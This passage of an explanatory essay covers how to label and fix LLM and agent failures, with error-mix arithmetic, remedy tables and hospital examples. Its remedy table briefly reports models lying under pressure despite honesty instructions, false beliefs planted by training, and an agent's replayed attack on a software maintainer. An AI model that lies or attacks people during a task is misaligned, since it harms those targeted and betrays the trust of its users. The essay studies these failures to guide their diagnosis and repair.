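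In TRAIL, only 29% of steps contained an error. If the reviewers changed labels only on those steps, they revised almost one in five of them. The reviewers were also checking existing labels, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled from scratch. The same applies to the model that accepted 91% of ErrorMap's diagnoses, since a plausible diagnosis is easy to accept. The 25 changed cases are a better guide to how stable the labels are.

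Automatic labelling thus works fairly well for deciding whether a broad kind of failure occurred, but badly for finding the step and cause. More recent results support this. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a manual check confirmed the main MAST label in 35 of 40 runs. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that different judge models disagreed about the detailed cause of a failure even when given identical inputs. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), Bi, Gao and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, working alone, attributed only 18% of failures correctly, and observed that models tend to confuse symptoms with causes. Current models may do better, but a hospital should measure their accuracy on its own cases before relying on them.

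Setting the categories in advance also helps. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues rebuilt ErrorAtlas with a different model and half the sample, they recovered only about half of the original categories, and the new version had no category matching factual errors. A hospital that used a model to generate new categories every month couldn't tell whether confabulations were becoming rarer.

Human labellers need written rules as well. When two members of Shah's team first decided which software projects belonged in their study, their kappa was 0.32. After they discussed their disagreements and refined the criteria, it was 0.83. The hospital could have two people label the same 40 failures independently, resolve their disagreements, write down the rule that resolved each one, and then label 40 new failures. Agreement on the new failures is the figure to report, because the labellers have already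 discussed the first 40.

### When one error leads to another

A run in TRAIL contains 5.7 errors on average, so a labeller has to decide which to count. ErrorMap counts the first major error, because the steps after it are likely to be wrong too. Bi and colleagues object that capable agents often notice and undo an early mistake, which then has nothing to do with the final failure. Their system keeps every candidate error with its evidence, then selects the one whose later effects best explain the outcome.

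An error can be common in runs that succeed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST's labels to three models investigating technical problems. "Incorrect verification", which means approving a faulty result, appeared in 94% of one model's failed runs, but also in 50% of its successful ones. For the other two models, the figures were 83% against 43% and 66% against 14%. The error is clearly associated with failure, but finding it in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure. An investigator who labels only failures won't see how often the same error occurs in successful runs, so it is worth labelling some of those too.

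Choosing the decisive error by reading is a judgement, but the investigator can test it by correcting one error and rerunning the task from that point. For example, the doctor's summary might give the daily dose as 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, and the weekly total as 35 milligrams.

- If correcting the daily dose brings the weekly total to 3.5, the second error was a consequence of the first, and the case counts as a single slip.
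- If the weekly total had been 40 milligrams, the model would have made an arithmetic error as well, since seven times 5 is 35. Both errors then need a label.
- If the summary had also passed through a faulty dose check, correcting either the slip or the check would have protected the patient. The hospital can start with whichever is cheaper to fix.

Each rerun needs a few repetitions, and so does an unchanged rerun for comparison, because some errors disappear by chance.

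Sometimes two causes still fit a failure after all the tests, and the label can be left undecided. Suppose that out of 100 failures, 40 are recall failures, 35 are execution errors and 25 could be either. Recall failures then make up between 40% and 65% of the batch. If the hospital would choose the same remedy at both ends of that range, it doesn't need to test further.

### What an average hides

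Published results usually give one correction rate for all errors. That rate depends on the mix of errors as well as on the method.

Take the seven uncertainty-based methods from the rewording experiments. On average, they corrected 29.5% of the recoverable errors they detected, 3.9% of the persistent ones and none of the abstentions. If 62% of the detected errors are recoverable, 36% are persistent and 2% are abstentions, the overall rate is

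0.62 × 29.5% + 0.36 × 3.9% + 0.02 × 0% = 19.7%

If 20% of the detected errors are recoverable and 80% are persistent, the overall rate is

0.20 × 29.5% + 0.80 × 3.9% = 9.0%

The method is the same in both cases, but it looks less than half as good on the second batch.

Suppose a rival method corrects only 25% of recoverable errors and 3% of persistent ones. On the first batch it would score 16.6%. If a hospital tested the better method on its own errors, measured 9%, and compared that with the rival's published 16.6%, it would buy the worse method.

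The correction rates are shares of detected errors, so both mixes must be too. Kim and colleagues report the 62/36/2 split for all wrong answers, but the split among detected errors is almost the same because the methods missed about a third of each main type. The methods corrected only about 13% of all wrong answers, including the undetected ones.

An average correction rate can also stay the same despite an important change in the errors. With the labels and correction rates from the prompts that allowed "I don't know", the overall rate again comes to 19.7%, even though nearly a third of the wrong answers had changed from confident errors to expressions of doubt.

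### Remedies for each type

Labels that name an error's cause are more useful for choosing a remedy than "recoverable" and "persistent", which describe only how the error responds to rewording. The table pairs each cause with the remedy to try first.

| Type | First remedy | What supports the pairing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input fault | Correct the input | Follows from the diagnosis | Removing it may expose a second error |
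| Recall failure | Have the model think first | Thinking recovered 40–65% of stored facts that the model had failed to recall, but at most about 20% of facts it hadn't stored | Thinking also helps with execution errors |
| Encoding failure | Supply a reliable source | Stating the right answer fixed most errors that survived repeated asking (*Not One Belief*) | Someone has to find the right source |
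| Confabulation | Allow "I don't know" and filter out unstable answers | Permission cut persistent errors from 36% to 4% of wrong answers | Right answers may disappear too |
| False belief | Supply a source now; retrain on many varied documents | Such training planted false facts that often withstood challenge | Removing a belief may be harder than planting one |
| Insincere statement | Remove the pressure or ask for honesty | An instruction to be honest raised honesty scores by 9–12% | The models were old and still lied |
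| Slip or lapse | Use thinking, a cleaner context or a program that checks the result | Thinking stopped earlier errors from causing new ones in running totals, and better tools helped agents | Thinking didn't help with long lists of rules |
| Misapplied rule | Tell the model to apply the rule mechanically, or let a program apply it | Misapplications by a poker agent fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions | One model in one game |
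| Possible violation | State the prohibition outright | Attacks fell from every replay to three of 25 | One incident, replayed with a simulated victim |

The evidence for supplying a source needs some care. *Not One Belief* tested 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and still got wrong when asked again. Further rounds of asking fixed between 1% and 4% of the answers, and a fresh conversation fixed none. A message containing the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. The model wasn't just copying the message, because when the message used an alternative name for the answer, the model was right 77% of the time but used that exact name only 49% of the time.

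So models usually accept a missing fact when given it. But a message that states the answer is an ideal source. Methods that had to supply the knowledge themselves corrected only about 20% of persistent errors. In a hospital, most of the difficulty may be finding the right page of the right guideline.

Most of the evidence in the table shows only that a remedy helps with the type it is meant for. The evidence on recall failures is stronger, because it compares the same remedy on two types. But even a difference in how well the remedy works on them doesn't prove that the types have separate causes.

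### Testing for separate causes

Suppose a remedy corrects 40% of type 1 failures and 10% of type 2 failures. The two types may have different causes, or type 2 may be a harder version of the same problem. A second remedy can help decide between these explanations. The rates below are invented.

| Pattern | Remedy | Type 1 corrected | Type 2 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | A | 40% | 10% |
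| One-sided | B | 60% | 25% |
| Crossed | A | 40% | 10% |
| Crossed | B | 15% | 45% |

In the one-sided pattern, B is stronger than A and type 2 is harder to fix with either, so a single scale of difficulty explains all four numbers. A single scale can't explain the crossed pattern, because type 2 would have to be harder than type 1 for one remedy and easier for the other. Neuropsychologists call a similar pattern in patients a double dissociation and use it to argue that two abilities depend on different processes, which it strongly supports but does not prove.

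By this standard, the evidence on recoverable and persistent errors is one-sided. Methods based on uncertainty and methods that supply outside knowledge both do better on recoverable errors, so persistent errors might just be harder.

Poor lookups may explain part of this result. The 81 errors in *Not One Belief* avoid that problem, but they don't complete a crossed pattern either, because stating the right answer would presumably correct recoverable errors at least as often. A single scale of difficulty again predicts that a weak remedy fixes only easy cases and a strong one fixes nearly everything.

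*A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) reports a similarly one-sided result. It sampled two models' current answers partway through their thinking, then let them continue briefly. Wrong answers that matched all of the model's recent answers became right in 5% to 10% of continuations, compared with 28% to 31% for those that matched fewer than half. More thinking corrects stable errors less often, but the experiment can't show whether those errors have a different origin.

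Failures that look easy to fix because the model seems close to the right answer can also be harder to fix than others. Sok and colleagues studied wrong answers where they could read the right answer from the model's internal activity. When they edited the activity to favour the right answer, these failures recovered 7 to 16 percentage points less often than comparable failures without a readable answer, in all eight models.

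Thinking can't separate recall failures from execution errors, because it helps with both. Supplying the fact should help only with recall failures, but that follows from the definitions, since in an execution error the model already had what it needed. A fair test of whether the two types have separate causes needs remedies that could in principle help either. For example, an investigator could collect recall failures and execution errors from equally long conversations, then compare how much thinking and a cleaned-up context help with each type. If thinking helped more with recall failures and the clean context helped more with execution errors, the case for separate causes would be much stronger.

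The replayed attack on the software project comes closest to half of a crossed result. True information about the maintainer didn't stop the attack, but a direct prohibition usually did. The other half would be to try the same two kinds of remedy, information and prohibition, on a false belief. The result would be crossed if a source on penicillins corrected the nurse's treatment plan but an instruction never to endanger patients didn't.

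Anyone running such a test should assign the labels before trying the remedies, and give both remedies to copies of the same failure.

Wrong labels make the types look more alike than they are. If the two groups are the same size and 20% of the labels in each are wrong, remedy A's true rates of 40% and 10% will appear as

0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% and 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%

The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, so poor labelling alone may explain why separate causes don't show up. Small batches cause the same problem. Fifty failures of each type are enough to tell 40% from 10%, but reliably telling 30% from 20% takes nearly 300 of each.

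### Is it cheaper to skip the sorting?

Careful labelling takes a long time. Deshpande and colleagues estimate that labelling one run takes about 110 to 120 minutes, including four rounds of checking, or more than 270 hours for all 148 runs. Applying every remedy to every failure avoids this work, and that is sensible for some remedies, such as the program that checks a summary's doses against the letter.

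Other remedies do harm when applied to every question. In *Not One Belief*, a model given the option to abstain declined to answer 94% of the questions it still got wrong on a second attempt, but also 62% of those it had been answering correctly. A pharmacist could therefore lose more useful answers than harmful ones, depending on how often the model is right without that option.

Automatic correction has a similar drawback. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a system that checks the claims in its answers and rewrites those that a verifier rejects. An audit found 284 false claims in the first drafts. In the final answers, 76 rejected claims remained. Of these, 49 were wrong, including 17 that the correction process had introduced. The other 27 had been right all along, but the system had rewritten them anyway.

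The system was still worth having, since only 1.7% of its final answers contained a genuine error. But evaluating only the first drafts would not have revealed the damage to correct claims. Before a hospital applies a remedy to every answer, it should also test the remedy on answers that are already right.

Remedies can also interfere with each other. Pasting in several documents supplies missing facts but lengthens the context, which makes execution errors more likely. Kim and colleagues found that methods using outside knowledge flagged all types of error at similar rates, so they used lookups on errors that a rewording might have fixed.

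A reasonable compromise is to apply the easy, harmless remedies to every failure, then sort a random sample of the failures that remain. With a sample of 100, a measured share of 36% is accurate to within about nine percentage points, which is enough to tell a batch dominated by missing facts from one dominated by slips. Software can run the rewording test on the whole sample, so people only need to review the cases it leaves unclear. The sample has to be random because a sample of failures that staff complained about would contain too many obvious errors and too few plausible ones.

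The mix of labels also goes out of date. If the uncertainty-based methods corrected their usual share of a 62/36/2 batch, persistent errors would make up about 43% of what remained. The same methods would then do worse on the remaining errors, and the hospital would need a different remedy. A new version of the model also changes the mix, so the hospital should draw a fresh sample after each change.
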